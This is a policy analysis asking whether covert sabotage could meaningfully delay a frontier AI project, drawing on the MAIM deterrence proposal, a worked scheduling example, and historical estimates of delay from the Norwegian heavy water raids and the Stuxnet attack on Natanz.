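# Can Covert Sabotage Meaningfully Delay a Fast AI Project?

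## What covert degradation is and how delay is measured

Covert degradation is secret action that makes a rival's program slower or less productive without openly destroying it. States have used it against one another's nuclear programs since the Second World War. More recently, security writers have proposed using it, or threatening to use it, against AI projects. They reason that a country far enough ahead in AI could dominate all the others. But an AI project may recover quickly by restarting from saved copies of its work or moving to other machines. Does secret sabotage matter if it delays such a project by only weeks or months?

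*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that favors deterrence and cooperation over an AI race, warns that if leading AI projects became very resistant to hacking and sabotage, a state that wanted to deter a rival could threaten only missile attacks. Ineffective covert sabotage could therefore be more dangerous than effective sabotage.

### Covert, clandestine and open action

In everyday speech, "covert" means secret, but intelligence officers use the word more narrowly. Pasquale and Johnson (2019), in *Covert Action as an Intelligence Subcomponent of the Information Instrument*, complain that the loose usage causes confusion. In their terms, a covert act conceals the actor, while a clandestine act conceals the action itself. Burning down a factory is covert if nobody can show which government did it, whereas hiding a listening device in a wall is clandestine if nobody finds it for years.

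The Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2018) gives the official US definitions. US law defines covert action as activity meant to influence conditions abroad without the government's role being apparent or publicly acknowledged. No statute defines clandestine activity, but Defense Department doctrine uses the term for operations that are themselves kept secret. Some computer network operations hide both the act and its sponsor.

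An open strike is a visible attack, usually military, that the attacker acknowledges or cannot plausibly deny. An operation can change category while it is under way. The United States ran the 2011 raid that killed Osama bin Laden under its covert-action law, and Pasquale and Johnson think the team might have left no evidence of American involvement if a helicopter had not crashed inside the compound.

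In this report, covert degradation includes both covert acts, which hide who is responsible, and clandestine acts, which hide that anything was done. A target that sees damage can start repairs the same day even if it can't identify the culprit, so hiding the actor mostly protects the attacker from retaliation. The delay keeps growing when the act itself is hidden, because the target continues to waste work.

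### The MAIM proposal

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang set out the best-known plan for using sabotage against AI projects. They argue that no great power would let a rival build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival would either control the system and be able to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone, including itself. Other states would therefore disable the project before it finished, and a state that expected this would hesitate to start. They call this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Their ladder of responses begins with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, which quietly makes a project's results worse. Next come overt cyberattacks that visibly disrupt data centers, then physical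 attacks on data centers or their power plants, and finally broader hostilities, including threats to non-AI targets. They want states to explain the ladder to one another in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war.

Hendrycks and colleagues model the covert step on Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. They suggest that AI might suit this kind of operation because the outcome of training is hard to predict even when nothing has gone wrong, so a disappointing model does not by itself reveal an attack. They expect some such operations to cause "minimal diplomatic fallout" and consider physical attacks probably unnecessary. Critics have disputed much of the scheme. The chapter on deterrence also treats sabotage as relatively easy without estimating how long a project would need to recover from the covert kind.

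### What a frontier AI project consists of

A frontier project builds the most capable AI models of its day. It needs specialized chips and data centers to house, power and cool them. The chips supply compute, the computing power for training, testing and running models. In a training run, thousands of chips work together for weeks or months while a model learns from data. Researchers and engineers settle most decisions about what to train by running smaller experiments first.

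Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 was equivalent to about 1.7 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. OpenAI's hardware drew 1.9 gigawatts, enough for roughly 1.5 million American homes, up from 0.6 gigawatts a year earlier. OpenAI rents nearly all of this hardware from cloud companies. In 2025 it divided its compute about evenly between research and development and serving its users.

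Final training runs can be a small part of an AI project's compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about a tenth went to the final runs that produced released models. The shares at two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, were about 23% and 12%. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and models that were never released. These shares don't show how much sabotaging a final run would delay a project, because everyone may be waiting for a run that takes only a tenth of the budget.

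### Local loss and program delay

Local loss is the equipment, output or working time that one site loses to an attack or accident. Program delay is how much later the whole program reaches a given milestone as a result. News reports nearly always describe local loss, because someone can photograph or count it. A state trying to hold back a rival cares about program delay, and a large local loss can cause very little delay.

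Project planners have a standard way to work out whether a delay to one task will delay the whole project. *Best Practice 6*, part of the US Government Accountability Office's scheduling guide, uses the example of building a house. Workers need two days to install the kitchen cabinets and one day to install the laundry room cabinets. They can do both jobs at once, but the plumber can start only when both are finished. The kitchen cabinets are on the critical path, the longest chain of tasks that must follow one another, so finishing them a day late delays the house by a day. The laundry room cabinets have a day of slack, which means they can be finished a day late without delaying the house.

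The step that sets the pace of a program is its bottleneck. Each day of delay there pushes back the finish by a day unless managers make up the time, while delay at other steps first uses up slack. GAO warns that an important task is not necessarily a critical one, and that the critical path moves as some tasks run late and others finish early. Both warnings apply to saboteurs as much as to builders. An AI project might be short of chips in spring and good experimental results by autumn. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues made the same distinction in abstract models of a contest between a project manager and an opponent with a limited budget. The opponent can delay only component tasks but is scored on when the whole project finishes.

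Spare capacity, meaning resources in use for other purposes that their owner can move to the damaged project, can also keep a local loss from delaying the whole program. AI developers seem to have a lot of it, at least on paper. OpenAI could in principle take chips away from serving customers, though it would lose revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced developers together had less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and its first guess is that the leading labs inside Google and Meta use about half of what their parent companies own. It is harder to say how fast anyone could move this capacity in an emergency.

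Time to detection is the interval between the start of a problem and when the owner notices it. An owner notices an explosion within seconds but may not notice a silent fault for months. A silent fault is an error that wastes work or lowers its quality without stopping the system or raising an alarm.

### A worked example

Suppose a project needs 120 units of work and completes 10 a month, so it will finish in 12 months. Sabotage silently wastes 30% of its output for the first three months, until the owner discovers and fixes the problem. In those three months the project completes 21 units instead of 30, leaving 99.

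At the old rate, the remaining 99 units take 9.9 months, so the project finishes after 12.9 months, 0.9 months (less than four weeks) late. The delay equals the share of output lost, 30%, multiplied by the three months the loss lasted.

Now suppose the owner is alarmed by the discovery and adds 20% more capacity. The project then completes 12 units a month, so the remaining 99 units take 8.25 months. It finishes after 11.25 months, three weeks earlier than it would have without the sabotage.

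| Case | Work left after 3 months | Monthly rate afterwards | Finish (months) | Against the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sabotage | 90 | 10 | 12.0 | on time |
| Sabotage, old rate resumes | 99 | 10 | 12.9 | 0.9 late |
| Sabotage, owner adds 20% | 99 | 12 | 11.25 | 0.75 early |
| No sabotage, owner adds 20% anyway | 90 | 12 | 10.5 | 1.5 early |

The third row is easy to misread without the bottom one. If the owner was going to expand at that point anyway, the right comparison is with 10.5 months, and the sabotage still delayed the project by 0.75 months. The sabotage backfired only if its discovery caused the expansion. Every historical case in which a program grew after an attack raises the same question of whether the attack caused the growth, and usually nobody can settle it.

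Expanding capacity by 10% would have cancelled the delay exactly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in 2025, or grew about 12% a month. At that pace, a 10% expansion would take less than a month. However, growth that the owner had already planned is part of the original schedule, so it does not count as recovery.

In the example, the delay depends most on how long detection takes. If the owner notices after one month, the delay is 0.3 months. If nobody ever notices, the project continues at 7 units a month and finishes after a little over 17 months, more than five months late.

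The 0.9-month estimate could be too low or too high. It assumes that the other 70% of the work is sound. If the fault had made everything built in those three months unusable, the project would start again with 120 units to do and finish three months late. The estimate also assumes that the owner needs no time or effort to find the cause, repair it and check for other problems. But it treats every unit of work as part of the bottleneck, so it overstates the delay if some of the lost work was on tasks that could run late without holding up the project.

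### When a delay is meaningful

Whether a 0.9-month delay is large depends on what it is compared with. Three comparisons are useful, and an operation can pass one and fail another.

One way to judge a delay is to compare it with the project's lead over its nearest competitor. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's AI testing center, judged that a Chinese model released in June 2026 roughly matched an American one from December 2025, a gap of six months. In May, CAISI had put DeepSeek V4, another Chinese model, about eight months behind. A delay of 0.9 months closes about an eighth of a seven-month lead and leaves the order of the two countries unchanged.

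America's lead over China in AI is disputed. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI in tests of front-end coding, which means building the parts of a website that users see. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) took this as a sign that estimates of a comfortable lead no longer hold. One coding ranking is thin evidence for such a broad claim, and all these comparisons rest on models that outsiders can test. But the same sabotage matters more in a close race. If the true gap has shrunk to a few weeks, a delay of a few weeks decides who reaches a given capability first.

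A delay can also be compared with the time the attacker needs, which for MAIM is long. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe MAIM as preemption, which works without retaliation and without anyone knowing who carried out the sabotage. It aims to hold off dangerous projects "for some years", until states can agree on something easier to verify. If "some years" means two, an attacker relying on damage alone would need about 27 successful operations like the one in the example, against a target that learns from each. But Hendrycks and Khoja also expect the threat of sabotage to make a rival spend heavily on protection, which takes resources from research.

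Other purposes need much less time. A government might want a month to confirm an intelligence report, open talks or finish a model of its own. How much a month helps depends on how fast the danger is approaching. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections, fully automated AI research takes months to years to produce superintelligence. David Abecassis, one of the critics they answer, thinks it could take days to weeks. If Abecassis is right, a month's delay could be longer than the whole period in which rivals might react, provided the attacker acts before that period starts.

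The remaining comparison is between the delay and the operation's cost and risk. According to the Congressional Research Service, governments generally choose covert action to influence events without an escalation that could draw them into a large military commitment. That advantage lasts only while the operation stays secret, and former CIA director William Colby held that one should assume the American role in a covert action will become public at some point. An attacker who follows Colby's advice has to weigh the delay against the likely consequences of exposure, which are sabotage of its own AI projects, the loss of whatever access it had, and a rival that now takes security seriously.

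An estimate of delay also has to include the chance that the operation speeds the rival up. In the worked example, the operation delays the rival by 0.9 months if the rival only repairs the fault, but speeds it up by 0.75 months if the discovery prompts the 20% expansion. If the probability of that expansion is above about 55%, the operation brings the rival's finish date forward on average.

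## Heavy water sabotage in Norway, 1942–1944

During the Second World War, the Allies tried four times to cut off Germany's nuclear researchers from heavy water, a rare form of water that came almost entirely from one factory in occupied Norway. A commando raid failed in 1942. Saboteurs wrecked the equipment in February 1943, but the factory recovered within months, and American bombers attacked it that November. In 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry carrying away the remaining stock. *The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes et al., 1995) describes the four operations as perhaps the first attempt to stop the spread of nuclear weapons by military action. The operations are also an early example of a sequence that worries some critics of an AI race, in which a program recovers quickly from secret sabotage and an open attack follows.

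### Why Germany depended on one Norwegian plant

In a nuclear reactor, neutrons split uranium atoms, and each split releases more neutrons that can split other atoms. These new neutrons move too fast to do this well, so the reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. *An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998) lists three practical moderators for a reactor that runs on natural uranium: heavy water, extremely pure graphite and beryllium. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, is by far the best of the three.

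The Americans used graphite for their first reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe tested graphite too and found that it absorbed too many neutrons. After the war, Werner Heisenberg, the best-known physicist in the German program, helped spread the story that Bothe's measurement was a blunder that misdirected the program. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations* (2024), however, argues that the graphite available in Germany was impractical for a reactor. According to Waltham, Bothe's group suspected impurities and worked out how to refine the graphite further, but Army Ordnance, the weapons office that paid for the research, refused to fund the trials. Walker, in *Nazis and the Bomb*, also rejects the blunder story. In his account, the Germans chose heavy water because Norway seemed able to supply enough at a relatively low cost.

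A ton of ordinary water contains only about 150 grams of heavy water, and separating it takes an enormous amount of electricity. Norsk Hydro had both the water and the power at Vemork, near Rjukan in southern Norway, where it ran the world's largest plant for splitting water with electric current to make hydrogen for fertilizer. In 1934 it began collecting heavy water as a by-product in a small unit in the plant's cellar.

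After Germany invaded Norway in April 1940, the chemical company I.G. Farben took control of Norsk Hydro and raised heavy water output from 20 liters to about a ton a year. German scientists estimated that a reactor would need four to five tons. They designed equipment that would let the Vemork plant produce that much every year, and the occupiers made the Norwegians install and pay for it. At the end of 1941 two of the scientists proposed a second plant in Germany, but Army Ordnance preferred Norway because it was cheaper.

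### The four operations

The British decided in the spring of 1942 to stop production at Vemork. On 19 November, two bombers left Scotland towing two gliders that carried 34 British soldiers in total. Both gliders and one of the bombers crashed in bad weather. Forty-one soldiers and airmen died, some in the crashes and others killed by their German captors. No civilians died, and the plant went on working.

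On the night of 27–28 February 1943, nine Norwegian soldiers trained in Britain reached the cellar and blew up the 18 cells that carried out the last stage of concentration. Nobody died on either side. About 500 kilograms of heavy water was lost, according to Waltham. The historian Ole Kristian Grimnes writes that the raid put the unit out of action for one and a half to two months but stopped production for five. Production probably took longer to resume because rebuilt cells start out empty and water has to pass through many stages before it is concentrated enough to use. Hydro's company history, *The Heroes of Telemark*, similarly reports that production restarted within six months.

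On 16 November 1943, 173 American bombers attacked Vemork and Rjukan, killing 21 Norwegians. The bombs badly damaged the factory, the power station and the water pipelines, but did little damage to the heavy water cells in the cellar. The Germans nevertheless ended production and decided to send their stock of partly concentrated heavy water to Germany.

Three Norwegian saboteurs sank the ferry carrying that stock across Lake Tinn on 20 February 1944, killing fourteen Norwegians and four German soldiers. According to PBS, the Allied high command had expected Norwegian deaths and judged them "regrettable but necessary". Most of the cargo sank, but it held only about 500 kilograms of heavy water, much of it still diluted, according to the shipping manifest.

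### How much delay the attacks caused

The February raid set back the supply of heavy water by about six to 11 months. Five of those months were lost production. The rest is the time needed to replace the 500 kilograms of destroyed stock, either six months at a ton a year or little more than one month at the higher rate the Germans were planning.

| Operation | Norwegian deaths | Heavy water lost | Delay to supply |
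|---|---|---|---|
| Glider raid, November 1942 | 0 | none | none |
| Sabotage, February 1943 | 0 | 500 kg and five months' output | 6–11 months |
| Bombing, November 1943 | 21 | all later output | nearly 18 months, to the end of the war |
| Ferry sinking, February 1944 | 14 | about 500 kg | permanent, since production had ended |

On these figures the bombing achieved more than the sabotage, even though the saboteurs destroyed every cell they aimed at and the bombers destroyed almost none. Production ended because the Germans chose not to continue, and accounts of their reasons differ. Waltham thinks they were mainly afraid that more raids would endanger the production of explosives at the same site. Knut Haukelid, one of the saboteurs, credited Norsk Hydro's managers with convincing the Germans that making more heavy water was useless even if they rebuilt. *Notes on the history of nuclear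 physics* (Reader and Clark, 2013) quotes Haukelid's account to show that the bombing succeeded in this indirect way. Both explanations can be true, since officials already worried about their explosives would have been easier to persuade. A government that badly wanted heavy water might have repaired the factory again, as the Germans had after the February raid.

The ferry sinking depended on the bombing, because the Germans shipped the stock across the lake only after they had given up on Vemork. But without the sinking, Germany would have had half a ton more heavy water to concentrate at home.

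Jomar Brun, the engineer who had helped set up heavy water production at Vemork, later calculated that Germany received about 2.5 tons from the plant and might have received twice as much without the Allied operations. Vemork was very difficult to replace, and the effort to build a plant in Germany dragged on for a year amid disputes with I.G. Farben over prices and patents. Researchers ran short of heavy water, and moisture from the air diluted what they had.

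### Why the Allies turned to bombing

Joachim Rønneberg, who led the February raid, attributed the bombing to the plant's recovery. He recalled in the volume by Njølstad and colleagues that production had restarted "a bit quicker than the British and Americans had expected". His account fits the dates, since a five-month stoppage would have ended around the end of July 1943, three and a half months before the bombing.

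But some Allied officers had wanted to bomb Vemork long before the plant was sabotaged and recovered. Neal Bascomb, who wrote a book about the raids, told National Geographic (2016) that the Americans favored bombing in early 1942 and that the British were willing. Leif Tronstad, a Norwegian chemist who had helped plan the heavy water plant and was in exile in Britain, argued against it. The Nuclear Museum gives his two reasons: bombs might hit ammonia tanks close to where civilians lived, and they were unlikely to reach the heavy water cells in the basement. When the Allies bombed the plant in November 1943, the bombs did not reach the cells, and 21 people died in the raid.

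Rivalry between allies also played a part. Waltham writes that General Leslie Groves, the head of the American bomb project, resented British control of special operations in Norway and wanted the job done "properly", from the air. The British doubted that a second raiding party could get in, because the Germans had strengthened the guard.

The bombing was an old plan that the Allies had put aside while sabotage looked promising. The February raid spared Rjukan's residents a major air attack for more than eight months, but the plant's quick recovery removed the main argument for holding back. The Allies probably would not have sent 173 bombers if the cells had stayed out of action, though their commanders already preferred bombing before the plant recovered.

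From the spring of 1943, the British were coming to believe that Germany gave its nuclear research low priority and did not expect a bomb in time for the war. Grimnes concludes that the later attacks went ahead when the British, at least, were less worried than before. Growing fear of a German weapon is therefore a poor explanation for the decision. The British could not be sure, and attacking again seemed safer than trusting the reports.

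Two features of the case make it a weak guide to what rival states would do in peacetime. First, the Allies were already at war with Germany, so bombing Vemork was not an escalation they had been trying to avoid. Second, the February raid was secret only until it happened. The saboteurs wore uniform so that the Germans would blame soldiers and spare the local population, so the raid was not covert in the strict sense, and the Allies did not give up a deniable method when they turned to bombing.

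### Whether heavy water set the pace

Losing heavy water could delay a German bomb only if Germany was trying to build one. In the winter of 1941–42, Army Ordnance asked its scientists when it could expect nuclear weapons. They answered that a bomb was possible in principle but would take a lot of resources and would not be ready soon. According to Walker, Army Ordnance then decided to keep the work at laboratory scale rather than expand it to the industrial scale a bomb required. The first Allied raid came in November 1942. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled in his memoirs that he had dropped the bomb project by that autumn, after the physicists told him to expect nothing for three or four years.

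The size of the program fits this account. Waltham notes that it never employed more than 70 scientists, only 40 of whom spent more than half their time on the reactor, while the United States spent $2 billion on its own project. Reed (2025), reviewing Walker's later book in *Mark Walker, Hitler's Atomic Bomb*, lists poor coordination, low priority and limited resources among the causes of the German failure. In an interview published by Stadt Haigerloch, the town where the last German reactor stood, Heisenberg said the decision against a bomb "made us very happy" because it left money for reactor experiments. His account needs some caution, since Reed also points out that some of the scientists later presented themselves as resisters.

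Historians still disagree about how far the weapons work went. *The Peculiarities of the German Uranium Project (1939–1945)* (Popp and de Klerk, 2023) finds no work on a bomb or on plutonium, the explosive that a reactor can make. Walker describes a 1941 patent application for making plutonium in a reactor, and a small group that tested some kind of nuclear device in the last months of the war. Even on Walker's account, nobody was building the factories that would have been needed after a successful reactor. No later step in the bomb project was being held up by a lack of heavy water, so losing several months' supply did not delay the project.

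Even an estimate generous to the Germans leads to the same conclusion. The United States achieved its first chain reaction on 2 December 1942 and had a bomb in July 1945, a little over two years and seven months later. If a German reactor had started working on the day of the February 1943 raid, and Germany had then matched the American pace with a fraction of the money, its bomb would have been ready in October 1945, five months after Germany surrendered.

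Scientific American's *Operation Gunnerside* takes the opposite view, that the months of delay "may very well have prevented a German victory", because a German bomb even a few months before the war ended could have changed its outcome. That reasoning would apply to a program months from a bomb, but Germany's was years away and had stopped trying to build one. Physics World's *A daring raid*, a review of Bascomb's book, is more accurate in treating a few months without heavy water as one problem among many.

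The attacks had a greater effect on the reactor. Germany needed four to five tons of heavy water by its own estimate and received 2.5. If Brun is right that it might have received about five without the Allied operations, they may have kept Germany from having enough for a reactor. Grimnes thinks the shortage was plausibly one cause of the reactor's failure, along with the project's low priority and the bombing of German research sites.

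The last German reactor, B-VIII, needed more uranium and a better design as well as more heavy water. It had 664 uranium cubes hanging in 1.5 tons of heavy water, and it fell short of a self-sustaining reaction in the spring of 1945. *Piles of piles* (2020), which compares the wartime reactors, finds that an American heavy water reactor of 1944 contained almost twice as much uranium, and that the Germans had made design errors they no longer had time to correct.

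The February raid was about as successful as sabotage can be. It destroyed its target, killed nobody and deprived Germany of at least half a year's supply of heavy water. But it barely delayed a German bomb, because heavy water was not the bottleneck. The Allies had little way of knowing that in 1942. British intelligence had contacts inside Norsk Hydro and could follow Germany's efforts to increase production, but it knew next to nothing about the research that the heavy water was for. The Allies saw the rising demand and reasoned that since their own scientists were working toward a bomb, the Germans might be too.

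## Stuxnet and the Natanz enrichment plant

Stuxnet was a computer worm that broke uranium centrifuges at Natanz in Iran, probably in 2009 and perhaps as early as 2007. *The technopolitics of cybersecurity* (Aanonsen, 2025) names the United States and Israel as its main developers. Unlike the raid on Vemork, Stuxnet hid both the attacker and the attack, and Iranian engineers saw centrifuges failing without knowing that anyone was sabotaging them. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang chose Stuxnet as their model for covert sabotage of AI projects, so it matters how long it delayed Iran's enrichment program.

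Estimates of the delay Stuxnet caused range from zero to two years, even though inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, reported every few months how many centrifuges Natanz had, how many were running and how much uranium they had enriched.

### What Stuxnet did to the centrifuges

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that splits easily. A centrifuge spins uranium gas very fast to separate the lighter uranium-235 from the rest. Many power reactors run on uranium with a modest share of uranium-235, while weapons need a much higher share, as Farwell and Rohozinski (2011) explain in *Stuxnet and the Future of Cyber War*. A single centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so Iran connected them in groups of 164, called cascades, and ran many cascades side by side. Natanz mainly produced low-enriched uranium, with about 3.5%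 uranium-235.

Iran's standard centrifuge, the IR-1, broke often. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, cite officials close to the IAEA who put the failure rate at up to 10% a year. Iran made up for the IR-1's unreliability by using large numbers of them. Langner (2013), in *To Kill a Centrifuge*, writes that Iran could manufacture centrifuges faster than they crashed, and that technicians could isolate a failing machine from its cascade and replace it while the others kept spinning.

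Stuxnet interfered with the computers that controlled the centrifuges and put the machines under more strain than they could withstand. Meanwhile, the control room displayed normal readings from weeks earlier. Aanonsen writes that managers blamed human error, so the worm also made Iran doubt its own staff. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) recounts that the worm then spread far beyond Natanz, apparently by accident, and that a Belarusian antivirus firm found it in June 2010.

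### Estimates from nothing to two years

Albright and his co-authors at the Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group that follows the IAEA's reports closely, found that Iran had removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz in late 2009 or early 2010. That was unusually many, since the plant had 8,692 centrifuges at the time and even a 10% annual failure rate would have broken only about 870 in a whole year. In February 2011 the institute judged that Stuxnet had slowed the plant's expansion but, as Dawn reported, "did not stop it or even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium.

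Others thought the setback was much longer. American officials put it at 18 months to two years, an estimate that The New York Times reported in 2012 and that Inquiries Journal's *Stuxnet* repeats. Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, also estimated two years. Both estimates cover Iran's whole nuclear program, whereas the institute assessed one plant.

*The Pleasures of Self-Deception* (Jones, 2011) found no slowdown in uranium production. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) argued that the attack may even have left Iran better off. Albright, Jones and Barzashka all used the IAEA's reports.

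### What the inspectors counted

Jones used the IAEA's running totals to calculate how much uranium Natanz enriched each month. His figures are evidence against the claim that Stuxnet crippled the plant.

| Date | Cascades running | Low-enriched uranium per month |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2009 | 30 | 53 kg |
| Early November 2009 | 24 | 57 kg |
| Most of 2010 | 23–24 | about 80 kg |
| Early November 2010 | 29 | 91 kg |

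Natanz had trouble keeping its cascades running for about 17 months. The damage was concentrated in one module of 18 cascades. Twelve of them were enriching uranium in June 2009 but only six in November, and Iran had disconnected 11 by the end of January 2010. Even so, the plant's rate of enriched uranium production never fell during the 17 months, and by the end it was about 70% higher than at the start.

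Fewer cascades could produce more uranium because, by Jones's calculation, each centrifuge was doing about 75% more work. Albright and colleagues pointed out, however, that from February 2010 Iran was using more raw uranium for each kilogram of product, which could mean that the centrifuges were working inefficiently. Output was also far below what the IR-1's design allowed.

Measured by the number of centrifuges installed, Natanz lost more than a year of growth, which is much closer to the American officials' estimate. Iran had been adding centrifuges steadily until it reached 8,692 in November 2009. Fourteen months later it had about 9,000, according to Albright and Stricker in *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*. But they also report that Iran was having trouble buying materials abroad, which would have slowed its expansion even without the worm.

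Jones calculated that if production had fallen in proportion to the number of cascades, by 20–23% for 18 months, Iran would have lost about four months' output. He was responding to officials who said Iran was three to five years from a weapon, up from earlier estimates of a year or less. He objected that losing about a fifth of the running centrifuges could not make Iran take three to five times as long to get one.

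### What would have happened without Stuxnet

Measuring a delay requires comparing what happened with what would have happened without Stuxnet. The inspectors could count only what happened, so any estimate of the delay depends on an assumption about what would have happened otherwise. Jones's figures make it possible to see how much the estimate depends on that assumption.

Jones calculated that 1,900 kilograms of low-enriched uranium would be enough, after further enrichment, for one nuclear weapon. In late November 2009, Iran's total production was about 670 kilograms short of that amount. Iran produced the rest in 8.4 months with about 24 cascades, passing 1,900 kilograms in August 2010. How much sooner would it have reached that total without sabotage?

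| Assumed course without sabotage | Output per month | Time to make 670 kg | Delay due to sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production stays at its 2009 rate | 57 kg | 11.8 months | none (Iran was 3.4 months early) |
| 30 cascades run, each as productive as in 2010 | 100 kg | 6.7 months | 1.7 months |
| All 53 installed cascades run, each as productive as in 2010 | 177 kg | 3.8 months | 4.6 months |

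Jones's claim that there was no slowdown rests on the comparison in the first row, which leaves out the possibility that Iran would have improved its centrifuges anyway and had more of them running. The last row overstates the effect of the sabotage, because it attributes every idle machine to the attack even though the plant had always had trouble keeping its machines running. The middle row seems the fairest, since Iran had already run 30 cascades and did reach that output per machine. Adding the smaller losses between June and November 2009 would lengthen the delay in that row by two or three weeks, to a little over two months.

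Even this comparison assumes that sabotage did not affect production before the summer of 2009, but it may have. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) reports that an earlier version of the worm was apparently active by late 2007, the year Iran began producing enriched uranium. If that version did much damage, sabotage had already lowered the 2009 figures, and the true delay was longer.

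Comparing Natanz's actual output with its design output has the opposite fault. It overstates Stuxnet's effect by including losses caused by the IR-1 centrifuge's own weaknesses. Langner thinks the IR-1 achieved at best half its theoretical performance, probably because Iran ran it gently to keep it from breaking. Albright and colleagues cite an official who described similar caution in mid-2008.

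It isn't certain that Stuxnet broke the 1,000 centrifuges. Albright and colleagues thought the worst-hit module might have had badly made parts, but this did not explain why the machines had run for so long before failing. They also could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment the worm targeted. Langner concedes that the problems of 2009 could in theory have had a completely different cause. But Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, admitted in November 2010 that a software attack had caused problems in a "limited number" of centrifuges. Stuxnet probably broke many of the 1,000, but the public evidence doesn't show how many.

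None of the rows in the table comes near 18 months. The American officials may have had secret information, or assumed that Natanz would otherwise have grown very fast. They were also estimating how long a weapon was delayed, which is harder to define than a delay in enriching a given quantity of uranium. Most international analysts believed in early 2011 that Iran had not decided to build a bomb, according to Albright and Stricker. The United States thought Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for a bomb in about a year if it chose to. As with wartime Germany, it is hard to say how much sabotage delayed a weapon that the government may not have been trying to build.

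Albright and Stricker had a better argument for a long delay, based on Iran's shortage of centrifuge materials, but the shortage did not hold Iran back for long. They estimated that Iran had enough material for only 12,000 to 15,000 IR-1 centrifuges in total. It had about 9,000 in place and had already broken 2,000, so losing 1,000 to Stuxnet used up 7–8% of all it could ever make. If materials were the bottleneck, that loss would have been permanent. Even so, the Cato Institute reports that Iran's stockpile of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kilograms in 2008 to 8,271 in 2013.

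### Whether discovery helped Iran

According to Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013), Barzashka argues that the attack, once Iran learned of it, exposed weaknesses at Natanz that would otherwise have stayed hidden and may have encouraged Iran to improve its security. Iran afterwards had more centrifuges and enriched uranium to higher levels. Intelligence agencies rejected her conclusion and insisted that Stuxnet had slowed production.

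Iran could hardly have fixed weaknesses it did not know about, so that part of the argument is plausible. The growth in centrifuges is weaker evidence, because Iran was already adding them before anyone found the worm, and we cannot tell from the inspectors' figures whether the discovery made it expand faster.

Barzashka also thought the attack had misled Iran's opponents. Iran increased its potential to build weapons, she wrote in a passage quoted by Datamation, "while the world thought its nuclear programme had been set back". Jones had made much the same complaint two years earlier. He thought journalists had combined official talk of technical problems with news of the worm into a comforting story that the production figures did not support. He took the idea of self-deception from the intelligence analyst Roberta Wohlstetter, who had described how British analysts before the Second World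 War convinced themselves that Germany's battleship Bismarck complied with a treaty.

An attacker that gains three months but believes it has gained three years may waste most of those three months. But the same mistake can postpone open conflict. Albright and Stricker welcomed Iran's setbacks because the delay left more time for diplomacy and made military strikes less imminent. The open attacks on Iran's nuclear sites came much later.

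### Why secrecy limited the damage

Stuxnet could probably have done more harm if its makers had not cared about being found. If hundreds of centrifuges had failed at once, Iranian engineers would have looked for a common cause, and they could have removed the worm once they found it. The Institute for Science and International Security notes that the earlier version attacked only six of a module's 18 cascades. It could therefore have damaged many centrifuges without making the operators suspicious.

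To stay hidden, Stuxnet could break only as many centrifuges as Iran might blame on its own unreliable machines. Natanz already lost hundreds of its IR-1 centrifuges a year, so its operators would not be alarmed by some more failures. But Iran had planned for those losses, keeping spare machines and a way to replace broken ones without stopping production. The plant could therefore absorb most of the damage that was small enough to hide.

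In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Lindsay (2013) argues that Stuxnet was so complicated to build that it suggests attack is harder, and defense more practical, than people generally assume, and that such weapons slightly favor states that are already strong. He uses the case to dispute the view that hacking gives weak states a cheap way to hurt strong ones. In his judgment, Stuxnet "at best" slowed enrichment temporarily.

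Lindsay also argues that cyberattacks are most attractive when deterrence is intact. An attacker that fears retaliation for an open strike has good reason to choose an attack it can hide. But the same fear is also a reason to limit the damage, because a victim that suffers more harm will look harder for the culprit and want revenge more. It is therefore hard for a state to get the effect of an air raid while running only the risks of a secret operation.

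The attackers seem to have become less careful over time. Langner found that the early version of Stuxnet was much more complex than the later one. He speculates that by 2009 the attackers no longer cared much about being discovered, because they were more interested in testing a new kind of weapon than in delaying Iran. If he is right, some of Stuxnet's design had little to do with delay.

### The subversive trilemma

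Maschmeyer turns these limits into a general theory. A hacker secretly uses the target's own systems against it rather than bringing a bomb. He argues that this forces attackers to choose among speed, intensity and control. Speed is how quickly an operation produces effects after work on it begins. Intensity is how badly it harms each target and how many targets it hits. Control is the attacker's hold over the system and over the operation's effects.

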